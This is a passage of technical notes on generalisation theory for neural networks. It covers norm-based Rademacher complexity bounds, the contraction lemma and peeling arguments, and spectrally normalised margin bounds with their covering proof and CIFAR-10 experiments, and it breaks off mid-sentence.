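The bound can still depend on the dimension through $X$. Rebeschini (2022), in *Rademacher Complexity. Examples*, writes the same bound in terms of the largest single coordinate, which adds a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is now the number of coordinates. An image of 2,352 pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 48.5, and the bound for $B=10$ rises to 2.2. A limit $c$ on the sum of the absolute weights suits such inputs better. The bound is then $c\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$, where $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute coordinate, which gives 0.18 for $c=10$.

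Limiting the norm of $w$ to $B$ restricts the size of a linear function's outputs but does not remove any labellings, because halving $w$ leaves the sign of every output unchanged. Linear functions therefore shatter $n=50{,}000$ mutually perpendicular inputs of length 1 however small $B$ is. Fitting arbitrary labels with outputs of exactly $\pm1$ takes a $w$ of length $\sqrt n\approx224$, and for $B=224$ the Rademacher complexity is 1. With $B=10$, the class can still fit any labels, but only with outputs of size 0.045. Norm bounds are therefore useful only with a loss that depends on the size of the output, such as the margin loss of the next section.

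### The contraction lemma

The contraction principle from the previous section also lets us pass from linear functions to networks. Its precise form is the contraction lemma. If the functions $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_n$ each have a Lipschitz constant of at most $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\sigma_1\psi_1(f(x_1))+\dots+\sigma_n\psi_n(f(x_n))\big)\Big]\le\rho\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\sigma_1f(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_nf(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

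Using a different $\psi_i$ for each example lets the lemma cover losses, which depend on the label $y_i$ as well as on the output.

The proof replaces one $\psi_i$ at a time. Hold all signs except $\sigma_1$ fixed, and let $A(f)$ be the rest of the sum. Averaging over the two values of $\sigma_1$ gives

$$\tfrac12\sup_{f,f'}\big[A(f)+A(f')+\psi_1(f(x_1))-\psi_1(f'(x_1))\big]\le\tfrac12\sup_{f,f'}\big[A(f)+A(f')+\rho\,|f(x_1)-f'(x_1)|\big].$$

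Exchanging $f$ and $f'$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so we may assume that $f(x_1)\ge f'(x_1)$ and drop the absolute value. The right-hand side then equals the average over $\sigma_1$ of $\sup_f[A(f)+\rho\,\sigma_1f(x_1)]$. Repeating the step for the other examples completes the proof.

A second version of the lemma has absolute values around both sums. It requires $\psi_i(0)=0$ and has $2\rho$ in place of $\rho$. The extra factor of 2 hardly matters when we apply the lemma once, but for a deep network we apply it once per layer, and the bound gains another factor of 2 each time.

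### One hidden layer and the path norm

A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the lemma lets us remove it. Consider a network with $m$ hidden units,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^mw_j\,\phi(\langle u_j,x\rangle),\qquad\phi(z)=\max\{z,0\}.$$

The lecture notes *Machine Learning Theory* (Ma, Lin and Wang, 2021) first limit the norms of the two layers separately, with $\|w\|\le B_w$ and $\|u_j\|\le B_u$ for every unit $j$. The resulting bound is $2B_wB_uX\sqrt{m/n}$, which grows with the width $m$, although wider networks often generalise better in practice.

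They then replace the two limits with a single limit on the path norm,

$$C(f)=\sum_{j=1}^m|w_j|\,\|u_j\|,$$

and prove that the class of networks with $C(f)\le C$ has complexity at most $2CX/\sqrt n$, whatever the width. Since $\phi(az)=a\,\phi(z)$ for every $a\ge0$, we can move the length of each $u_j$ outside the ReLU and write the network as a weighted sum of units with incoming weights of length 1. The absolute weights in this sum add up to at most $C$. The sum over signs is then at most $C$ times the best that a single unit can achieve:

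$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S\le\frac Cn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|u\|\le1}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\phi(\langle u,x_i\rangle)\Big|.$$

Removing the absolute value introduces a factor of 2, because the absolute value may equal either the sum or its negative. The contraction lemma then removes $\phi$, and the linear bound applies to what remains.

The first bound includes the factor $\sqrt m$ because it must hold for the worst distribution of weights across the units. If 512 units share the outgoing weight equally and all norms are at their limit of 1, the path norm is $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$, and both bounds are 0.20 for 50,000 inputs of length 1. If one unit has all the outgoing weight, the path norm is 1 and the path-norm bound falls to 0.009, while the first bound stays at 0.20.

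The path norm suits ReLU units because it does not change when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the function the same. Multiplying $w_j$ by 1,000 and dividing $u_j$ by 1,000 changes neither the network's output on any input nor $|w_j|\,\|u_j\|$, but it can change the sum of squared weights by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Weight decay penalises that sum, yet it is closely related to the path norm. The smallest value of $\tfrac12(w_j^2+\|u_j\|^2)$ over all rescalings of a unit is $|w_j|\,\|u_j\|$, so the two penalties have the same minimisers up to rescaling. The factoring step fails for other activation functions, and *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* describes meaningful path-norm bounds as hard to obtain for them.

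The three-point networks of the previous section show how the path norm can depend on the labels. If we treat each threshold as a weight on a constant input of 1, the weights that fit $+1,-1,+1$ have a path norm of about 60, and the weights that fit $+1,+1,+1$ have a path norm of about 20. A single unit that responds only to the constant input can also fit the constant labels, with a path norm of only 1.

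### Peeling a deep network

Now let the network have $L$ layers,

$$f(x)=W_L\,\phi(W_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x))),$$

and let $M_l$ be a limit on the Frobenius norm of $W_l$. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the complexity of this class by removing the layers one at a time from the top, an argument known as peeling.

The last layer is linear, so by Cauchy–Schwarz it contributes a factor $M_L$ and leaves the length of a vector, $\|\sum_i\sigma_i\phi(Wg(x_i))\|$. Here $W$ is the next weight matrix down and $g$ is everything below it. With $w_1,w_2,\dots$ as the rows of $W$, the squared length is

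$$\sum_j\|w_j\|^2\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\phi\big(\langle w_j/\|w_j\|,\,g(x_i)\rangle\big)\Big)^2.$$

The squared row lengths add up to at most $M_{L-1}^2$. Whatever the signs, the maximum therefore puts the whole budget into the single unit with the best direction, and so the width never enters the bound. The contraction lemma then removes $\phi$ at the cost of a factor of 2, because the length has introduced an absolute value. This leaves $2M_{L-1}$ times the length of $\sum_i\sigma_ig(x_i)$, an expression of the same form with one layer fewer. Repeating the step down to the inputs gives

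$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S\le2^{L-1}\,\frac{X\,M_1M_2\cdots M_L}{\sqrt n}.$$

Other norms give similar bounds. The path norm of a deep network is the sum, over all paths from an input to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along the path. Neyshabur and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity by the product of $2^L$, the path norm, the largest input coordinate and $\sqrt{\ln(2d)/n}$. Rebeschini limits the sum of the absolute weights into each unit to $\omega$ and gets a bound with a factor of $2\omega$ for each ReLU layer. This bound stays finite as depth goes to infinity only if $\omega<1/2$, a condition he calls restrictive and not needed in practice.

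Limiting the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights separately does not work for wide networks. If a layer contains $H$ copies of a unit, the next layer can average them with weights of $1/H$, which have a Euclidean length of only $1/\sqrt H$. Multiplying these weights by $\sqrt H$ raises their length only to 1 but makes the output $\sqrt H$ times as large, so a wide enough network can produce outputs of any size without breaking the limit.

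The factor $2^{L-1}$ comes from the absolute value. For an activation function with $\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$, Neyshabur and colleagues avoid the factor under a limit on absolute weights, because the class then contains the negative of each of its functions, so the absolute value has no effect. ReLUs lack this symmetry. Neyshabur and colleagues also give a three-point example in which taking weighted sums of a class's functions, with weights of either sign, and then applying a ReLU increases the complexity by a twelfth. An induction that bounds each layer's complexity by that of the layer below must allow for such increases, which compound with depth.

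### Reducing the exponential factor

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced the factor from $2^{L-1}$ to about $\sqrt L$ by peeling inside an exponential. Let $M=M_1\cdots M_L$. By Jensen's inequality, for any $\lambda>0$,

$$n\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S\le\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_if(x_i)\Big).$$

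The peeling argument still works inside the exponential. An absolute value still costs a factor of 2 per layer, since $e^{|z|}\le e^z+e^{-z}$, but these factors now collect inside the logarithm. After all the layers are gone,

$$n\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S\le\frac1\lambda\ln\big(2^L\,\mathbb E_\sigma e^{\lambda Z}\big)=\frac{L\ln2}\lambda+\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E_\sigma e^{\lambda Z},\qquad Z=M\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|.$$

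The doubling thus adds a term proportional to $L$ where it used to multiply the bound by $2^{L-1}$. The variable $Z$ has a mean of at most $MX\sqrt n$, by the linear calculation. Flipping one sign changes it by at most $2MX$, so it stays close to its mean, and the last term is at most $MX\sqrt n+\lambda M^2X^2n/2$. A large $\lambda$ shrinks the depth term and a small one shrinks the fluctuation term. The best compromise is $\lambda=\sqrt{2L\ln2}/(MX\sqrt n)$, which gives

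$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S\le\big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\big)\frac{X\,M_1M_2\cdots M_L}{\sqrt n}.$$

A function that grows faster than the exponential would reduce the depth factor further, but its average over the random signs is hard to bound.

The improved bound still contains the product of the norms, which can itself grow exponentially with depth. The last three columns of the table give this bound for 50,000 inputs of length 1 when every layer has the same Frobenius norm.

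| Depth $L$ | $2^{L-1}$ | $\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1$ | Bound, norms of 1 | Bound, norms of 1.5 | Bound, norms of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.6 | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 | 0.021 | 1.2 | 22 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 6.3 | 0.028 | 93 | 29,000 |

For a loss with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the limit on the gap is twice the complexity, so any entry above 0.5 in the last three columns is vacuous. A Frobenius norm of 2 is small for a wide layer. The identity matrix on 512 units, which leaves its input unchanged, has a Frobenius norm of 22.6, and nine such layers multiply the bound by about 1.6 trillion.

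### When the depth drops out

The table uses a Frobenius norm limit of 1 for each layer, and most networks that satisfy this limit produce outputs close to zero. A matrix that stretches four perpendicular directions equally and has a Frobenius norm of 1 has a spectral norm of only $1/2$. Ten such layers shrink their input by a factor of at least 1,000. A network avoids this shrinkage only if most of its layers have a spectral norm close to their Frobenius norm. The matrices in those layers must be close to rank 1, which means they respond to essentially one direction.

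Golowich and colleagues use this observation to derive a bound that does not depend on depth or width. Suppose the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most $M$ and the product of their spectral norms is at least $\Gamma$. Then at least one of the first $r$ layers has a ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm of at most $(M/\Gamma)^{1/r}$. For large $r$ this ratio is close to 1, so replacing that layer's weight matrix with a rank-1 matrix barely changes the network's output. Because a rank-1 layer passes on a single number, the modified network consists of a shallow network of at most $r$ layers that produces one number, followed by a Lipschitz function of that number. The class of such Lipschitz functions adds little complexity, however many layers it takes to compute them.

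A larger $r$ makes the replacement more accurate but leaves a deeper network to bound. The best choice gives a complexity of order

$$X\,M\cdot\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt{\ln(M/\Gamma)}}{n^{1/4}},\ \sqrt{\frac Ln}\right\}$$

up to logarithmic factors in $n$, where $\ln(M/\Gamma)$ counts as 1 if it is smaller. The first term does not contain the depth, but it shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, it is the smaller of the two for 50,000 examples only in networks with more than about 220 layers. Size-independence also requires both $M$ and $M/\Gamma$ to stay bounded as the network grows. Golowich and colleagues call this quite restrictive in practice, since layers with Frobenius norms of 2 already make $M$ equal to $2^L$.

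Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, removed the explicit depth factor for many networks without the slower rate. His bound uses limits on both the spectral and the Frobenius norm of every layer. Let $R(l)$ be the product of the spectral limits of the first $l$ layers divided by the product of their Frobenius limits, with $R(0)=1$. Then

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S\le\frac{15\,X\,M}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{R(0)+R(1)+\dots+R(L-1)}.$$

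If every layer's spectral limit is at most half its Frobenius limit, the sum stays below 2 at any depth. The sum grows in proportion to $L$ only if nearly all the early layers are allowed to be close to rank 1. The proof applies the exponential argument to successive blocks of layers and uses the spectral norms to show that the fluctuations between blocks are small. With the current constants, however, the factor is about 21 when the sum is 2, so the bound of Golowich and colleagues is smaller up to a depth of about 295.

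*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves bounds for another family of deep function classes, with an explicit depth factor that is almost always at most about $\sqrt L$ or $L$, depending on a constant of the class. For ordinary networks with norms above 1, however, the product of the norms affects the bound far more than a factor of $\sqrt L$ does.

### Lower bounds on the complexity

Any upper bound on the complexity of these classes must depend on the product of the norms. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) shows that, for inputs of length 1, the class of ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most $M$ has complexity at least a constant times $M/\sqrt n$, because the class contains linear functions with large weights. In *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025) give an explicit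 construction for networks with a limit on the sum of the absolute weights into each unit. Two ReLU units can reproduce any input coordinate, since $\phi(z)-\phi(-z)=z$, and the output weights can multiply it by half the permitted product of norms. For this norm, their lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on the product.

Limiting the spectral norm is not enough, although it is an attractive replacement for the Frobenius norm because it is 1 for the identity matrix at any width. Golowich and colleagues show that with spectral limits alone, the complexity can be as large as a constant times $XM\sqrt{h/n}$ for networks of width $h$, though beyond one layer their construction needs an activation function that acts on several units at once. Spectral limits do give one bound that does not depend on depth or hidden width, because they limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole network,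 but this bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. For images with 2,352 values, going from one example to 50,000 lowers it by less than half a percent.

In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Nong and Ledent (2026) object that lower bounds of this kind reflect the scale of the output more than the complexity of the class. They add that these bounds do not cover bounded losses or networks with spectral norms of about 1.

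The outputs of a class can have high complexity even when its classifiers don't, as a one-dimensional version of the previous section's linear example shows. Let the inputs be $+1$ or $-1$, and take the functions $x\mapsto kx$ with $|k|\le1{,}000$. For 50,000 inputs, the complexity of the outputs is about 3.6, which looks far too large for a useful bound. But apart from the zero function, the class contains only two classifiers, "same sign as $x$" and "opposite sign", and their complexity is 0.004. If the loss is clipped to between 0 and 1, the complexity of the losses also stays small, however large we allow $k$ to be. The contraction lemma doesn't show this because it uses the loss's Lipschitz constant but not its range.

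The objection does not apply to every lower bound. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a lower bound for two-layer ReLU networks that exceeds the network's Lipschitz constant by a factor of about the square root of the width. This bound does not hold for linear networks, so it reflects more than the scale of the outputs.

Neyshabur and colleagues also construct networks that fit arbitrary labels with outputs of a fixed size. For the 1,024 points whose ten coordinates are all $\pm1$, such a network has one hidden unit per point, with the point's coordinates as weights and a threshold of 9. Each unit outputs 1 on its own point and 0 on the others, so setting the output weights equal to the labels fits any labelling with outputs of exactly $\pm1$. Counting the thresholds as weights, the product of the two Frobenius norms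 is about 9,800. In this construction the number of points grows almost in proportion to the product of the norms, so a large product does permit a rich class. The upper bound is more pessimistic, since under it the required sample size grows with the square of the product.

These results leave open whether the gap for a bounded loss must grow with the product of the spectral norms when those norms are close to 1. If every spectral norm is 1.1, for example, the product over 50 layers is about 117.

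### Using the norms of the trained network

All of these bounds apply to a class that is fixed before anyone sees the data. As Golowich and colleagues point out, training usually imposes no limit on the norms, so nobody knows in advance which class will contain the trained network. We can't measure the trained network's norm $C(f)$ and use it as the limit, because that limit would depend on the sample.

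A union bound over the nested classes described in the previous section solves this problem. Before seeing the data, fix the norm levels $2,4,8,\dots,2^k,\dots$ and apply the theorem to the class of networks with norm at most $2^k$, for every $k$ at once. Allow the $k$-th statement a failure probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ all the statements hold together. After training, use the lowest level that is at least $C(f)$. If the complexity of the class with norm at most $C$ is at most $aC$, and the loss has Lipschitz constant $\rho$, then every network with $C(f)>1$ satisfies

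$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)+4\rho a\,C(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k(k+1)/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad k=\lceil\log_2C(f)\rceil.$$

The 4 replaces the usual 2 because the chosen level can be almost twice the actual norm. The last term grows only slightly, from 0.007 to 0.010 for a norm of 1,000, a sample of 50,000 and $\delta=0.01$. If the levels increased by 10% at a time, the chosen level would be at most 1.1 times the actual norm, and the last term would still be only 0.011.

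If we chose a separate level for each layer of a deep network, overshooting by up to a factor of 2 in every layer could multiply the bound by $2^L$. We can avoid this in ReLU networks by rescaling the layers so that their Frobenius norms are all equal, which changes neither the function nor the product of the norms. We can then choose a single level for the product, which overshoots by at most a factor of 2 for the whole network.

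## Dividing by the margin

Rescaling the weights changes their norm but none of the predictions, so the norm alone gives no information about the classification error. A useful bound must compare the norm with something that scales by the same factor, such as the margin. For a binary classifier with a single output, the margin on an example $(x,y)$ is $yf(x)$. It is positive if the prediction is correct, and its size is how far the output is from the point where the prediction changes. With several classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.

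Margin bounds are older than deep learning. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* traces large-margin linear classifiers to Vapnik in 1982 and bounds for two-layer networks to Bartlett in 1996. In boosting, which adds a simple classifier to a weighted vote in every round, margins explained why the test error could stay stable while the class of possible votes kept growing.

### The ramp loss

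The 0-1 loss jumps from 1 to 0 where the margin crosses zero, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the contraction lemma does not apply to it. The ramp loss replaces the jump with a slope of width $\gamma>0$. For a margin $m$,

$$\ell_\gamma(m)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }m\le0,\\1-m/\gamma&\text{if }0<m<\gamma,\\0&\text{if }m\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The ramp loss has a slope of magnitude $1/\gamma$ for margins between 0 and $\gamma$ and is flat elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is $1/\gamma$. It equals 1 on every mistake, so it is never below the 0-1 loss. It is also never above the loss that counts every margin below $\gamma$ as a mistake.

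The margin bound follows in three steps. The true error is at most the average ramp loss on the distribution. The theorem on Rademacher complexity bounds that average by the ramp loss on the sample plus twice the complexity of the ramp losses. By the contraction lemma, this complexity is at most $1/\gamma$ times that of the functions $yf(x)$, which is simply $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$ because $\sigma_iy_i$ is another fair coin. Let $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f)$ be the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

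$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f)+\frac{2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)}\gamma+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For linear functions with $\|w\|\le B$ on inputs of length at most $X$, the middle term is at most $2BX/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. With a larger $\gamma$, this term is smaller but more training examples count as mistakes. In the invented example below, $B=10$, $X=1$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, and the second column gives a trained classifier's margins.

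| $\gamma$ | Share of margins below $\gamma$ | Complexity term | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.04 | 0.40 |

With $\gamma=0.1$, the bound is almost vacuous, although the classifier gets at least 99% of the training examples right. With $\gamma=2$, the complexity term is small, but more than a third of the examples count as mistakes.

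The labels now affect the bound, even for a class that can fit any labels. In the previous section, linear functions with $B=10$ could fit any labels on 50,000 perpendicular inputs of length 1, but only with outputs of size 0.045. At $\gamma=0.045$, the complexity term is 2. At $\gamma=1$ it is only 0.09, but at most 100 of the 50,000 examples can have a margin of 1 or more, because the squared outputs add up to at most $B^2=100$. The class can fit random labels on these inputs, but not with a margin large enough for a useful bound.

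### Choosing $\gamma$ after training

The theorem holds for a $\gamma$ fixed in advance, while the table invites us to pick the best row after seeing the margins. The union bound over norm levels from the previous section already covers this choice. The ramp loss of $f$ with width $\gamma$ equals the ramp loss of $f/\gamma$ with width 1, and if the norm $C$ scales with the function, $f/\gamma$ has norm $C(f)/\gamma$. Applying the earlier result to $f/\gamma$ gives, for all $f$ and all $\gamma<C(f)$ at once,

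$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f)+4a\,\frac{C(f)}\gamma+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k(k+1)/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad k=\lceil\log_2(C(f)/\gamma)\rceil,$$

where $a$ is again the complexity per unit of norm, $X/\sqrt n$ for linear functions. In the invented example, the freedom to choose $\gamma$ raises the best bound from 0.20 to 0.29. The norm and $\gamma$ appear only as a ratio, so multiplying the last layer by 10 and using a $\gamma$ ten times as large changes nothing.

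The margin is also meaningless without the norm. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis, considers a hypothetical bound that divides a constant by $\gamma$ and ignores the weights. Scaling up the last layer would then shrink the bound toward zero for any network that fits its training data, including one trained on random labels.

### The spectrally normalised bound

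*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, replaces the previous section's product of Frobenius norms with a product of spectral norms times a correction factor for deep networks.

The correction measures how far each weight matrix $W_l$ is from a reference matrix $V_l$ that we choose before seeing the data. It uses the (2,1)-norm, here the sum of the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's rows, with one row for each unit's incoming weights. Writing $\|\cdot\|_2$ for the spectral norm of a matrix, the spectral complexity of a ReLU network is

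$$\mathcal S(f)=\Big(\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_2\Big)\Bigg(\sum_{l=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_l-V_l\|_{2,1}}{\|W_l\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Bigg)^{3/2}.$$

For other activation functions, the product also includes their Lipschitz constants. Let $h$ be the largest width of any layer, counting the input. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\Bigg(\frac{X\,\mathcal S(f)\ln h}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\Bigg),$$

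where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The bound holds for any number of classes, and that number does not appear in it separately.

For the previous section's nine identity layers of width 512, the product of the Frobenius norms is about 1.6 trillion. With zero reference matrices, $\mathcal S(f)$ is only $9^{3/2}\cdot512\approx13{,}800$, because each layer has a spectral norm of 1 and a (2,1)-norm of 512. With identity reference matrices, $\mathcal S(f)$ is zero. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky suggest identity matrices for ResNet, an image network whose layers add their output to their input, and use zero matrices for AlexNet.

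With zero reference matrices, scaling a layer leaves its ratio of norms unchanged, so $\mathcal S(f)/\gamma$ stays the same if $\gamma$ scales with the outputs. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) restates the bound without the correction, but the product alone is not enough, because the lower bound for two-layer ReLU networks in the previous section exceeds the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about the square root of the width.

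### Covering the class of networks

The proof approximates the infinite class of networks with finite sets. A cover of a set at resolution $\varepsilon$ is a finite subset such that every element of the set is within $\varepsilon$ of some member of the subset. The covering number $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest cover. For example, the points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a smallest cover of the interval from 0 to 1 at resolution 0.1, so its covering number is 5. In the proof, each setting of the weights gives a matrix of outputs on the $n$ training inputs, and the distance between two matrices is the Frobenius norm of their difference.

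The first step covers a single layer. Let the columns of $Z$ be the layer's inputs for the $n$ examples, so that its outputs before the ReLU are $WZ$, and suppose that $\|W\|_{2,1}\le b$. We can write $WZ$ as a sum with one term per weight. The term for $W_{ij}$ multiplies row $j$ of $Z$ by that weight and puts the result in row $i$ of an otherwise empty matrix. The *Deep learning theory lecture notes* then approximate this sum by random sampling:

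1. Rescale every term to a Frobenius norm of $b\|Z\|_F$, and draw it with probability equal to its original norm divided by $b\|Z\|_F$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these probabilities add up to at most 1. Any probability left over goes equally to some term and its negative, which cancel on average.
2. Average $k$ independent draws. The mean of this average is $WZ$, and its expected squared error is at most $b^2\|Z\|_F^2/k$. At least one set of draws must do as well as the expectation.
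3. Choose $k=\lceil b^2\|Z\|_F^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$, which brings the error down to $\varepsilon$. Each draw has at most $2h^2$ possible outcomes (a row, a column and a sign).

The logarithm of the covering number is therefore at most $k\ln(2h^2)$. This bound depends only logarithmically on the number of weights, whereas a grid over all the weights would give a bound with that number as a factor. A nonzero reference matrix $V$ shifts the whole cover by $VZ$ without changing its size.

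The second step combines the layers. We cover the outputs of the first layer, then the outputs of the second layer for each member of the first cover, and so on. The covering numbers multiply, so their logarithms add up. An error of $\varepsilon_l$ in layer $l$ can grow by the spectral norm of every later layer before it reaches the output. Let $s_l$ and $b_l$ be limits on $\|W_l\|_2$ and $\|W_l-V_l\|_{2,1}$, and let layer $l$ contribute a share $\alpha_l$ of the final error $\varepsilon$. The logarithm of the size of the full cover is then at most

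$$\frac{nX^2\ln(2h^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^Ls_l^2\Big)\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{(b_l/s_l)^2}{\alpha_l^2},$$

up to rounding. Minimising the sum subject to $\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_L=1$ gives shares proportional to $(b_l/s_l)^{2/3}$, and the sum becomes $\big(\sum_l(b_l/s_l)^{2/3}\big)^3$. Its square root is the correction in $\mathcal S(f)$, which explains the odd exponents. Two layers with ratios of 1 and 64 give a correction of about 70, compared with 128 if we split the error evenly.

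The third step turns covering numbers into Rademacher complexity. Moving the vector of class scores by a distance $t$ changes the margin by at most $2t$ and the ramp loss by at most $2t/\gamma$, so a cover of the outputs also gives a cover of the losses. Working with the whole vector avoids a factor of the square root of the number of classes, which earlier proofs paid because they treated each score separately. Dudley's integral then bounds the complexity of a class with values between 0 and 1 that contains the zero function:

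$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S\le\inf_{\alpha>0}\Big(\frac{4\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac{12}n\int_\alpha^{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon\Big).$$

The proof approximates each function through a sequence of covers, each twice as fine as the one before. Finitely many steps connect one cover to the next, and they get shorter as the covers get finer, so Massart's lemma bounds each level's contribution. The integral adds up these contributions.

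Here $\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)\le K^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $K$ is proportional to $X\sqrt n/\gamma$ times the spectral complexity. The integral is $K\ln(\sqrt n/\alpha)$, and choosing $\alpha=1/n$ gives a complexity of about $18K(\ln n)/n$. Since $K$ grows like $\sqrt n$, this shrinks like $(\ln n)/\sqrt n$. A single cover would give a rate of only $n^{-1/4}$, because it would have to approximate every function well and still be small enough for Massart's lemma. A union bound over the limits $s_l$ and $b_l$, the input norms and $\gamma$ extends the result to all networks and margins.

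### A PAC-Bayesian version

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derived a similar bound with the PAC-Bayes method, which analyses networks with randomly perturbed weights. Up to logarithmic factors, their complexity term is

$$\frac X{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_2\Big)\cdot L\sqrt h\,\Big(\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

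With zero reference matrices, the two bounds differ only in the correction. The PAC-Bayesian correction is never smaller, because the (2,1)-norm is at most $\sqrt h$ times the Frobenius norm. Splitting the error evenly among the layers in the covering proof would also give the factor $L$ outside a sum of squares. For the nine identity layers, both corrections are about 13,800. If a single unit in each layer had all the weight, the PAC-Bayesian correction would be $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$ times as large as the other.

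Neither correction is small for ordinary matrices. Neyshabur and colleagues compare their bound with the VC bound, which is of order $Lh/\sqrt n$, in the favourable case where $X\prod_l\|W_l\|_2$ is about as large as $\gamma$. If the layers have similar norms, their bound is smaller only when the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is well below $\sqrt{h/L}$. For nine layers of width 512, this threshold is 7.5, while the identity matrix has a ratio of 22.6. Unstructured weight matrices, such as random ones, do not meet the condition. The bound can improve on parameter counting only if training produces matrices that are close to low rank, have many similar units or have many rows close to zero.

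### Normalised margins on CIFAR-10

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested whether the ratio of margin to spectral complexity separates true from random labels. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 once with each kind of label, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and no regularisation. The raw margins looked similarly distributed in the two runs. They then divided every margin by $\mathcal S(f)$ and by the bound's factor for the size of the inputs and the sample. The normalised margins were clearly smaller for the random labels. Smaller normalised margins give a larger bound, so the measure correctly ranks the random labels as harder.

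In the same comparison, the normalised margins for MNIST, on which many methods reach a test error of about 1%, were far larger than those for CIFAR-10. When both data sets had random labels, the MNIST margins were slightly smaller. CIFAR-100, which divides the same kind of photographs into 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky consider this consistent with the network's high test error on CIFAR-100. It also suggests that the measure is coarse, since networks normally do much better than guessing on CIFAR-100 but cannot do so when labels are random.

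During training, the product of the spectral norms at first tracked the generalisation gap closely, unlike the ordinary Euclidean norm of the weights. But the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing by the margin removed this growth, and the distribution of normalised margins stabilised even though the weights did not. Weight decay had no visible effect on the distribution, which is consistent with experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which it had little effect on CIFAR-10 test accuracy. The plots use the sum of absolute weights instead of the (2,1)-norm, but Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky report that this made a negligible difference.

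The margin also limits how easily a change to the input can alter the prediction. If the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $\Lambda$, an input with margin $m$ must move by at least $m/(2\Lambda)$ before its predicted class changes. When Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky added random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, 5.86% of the predictions changed, compared with 0.04% for images with large margins.

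These results do not explain why training finds networks with large normalised margins. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes training as usually seeking a good trade-off between spectral complexity and margin. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky are more cautious and list it as an open problem to prove that stochastic gradient descent returns large-margin networks.

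The experiment also does not show that the bound is below 1, because the normalised margins leave out constants and logarithmic factors. For norm limits fixed in advance, the proof gives a complexity term of

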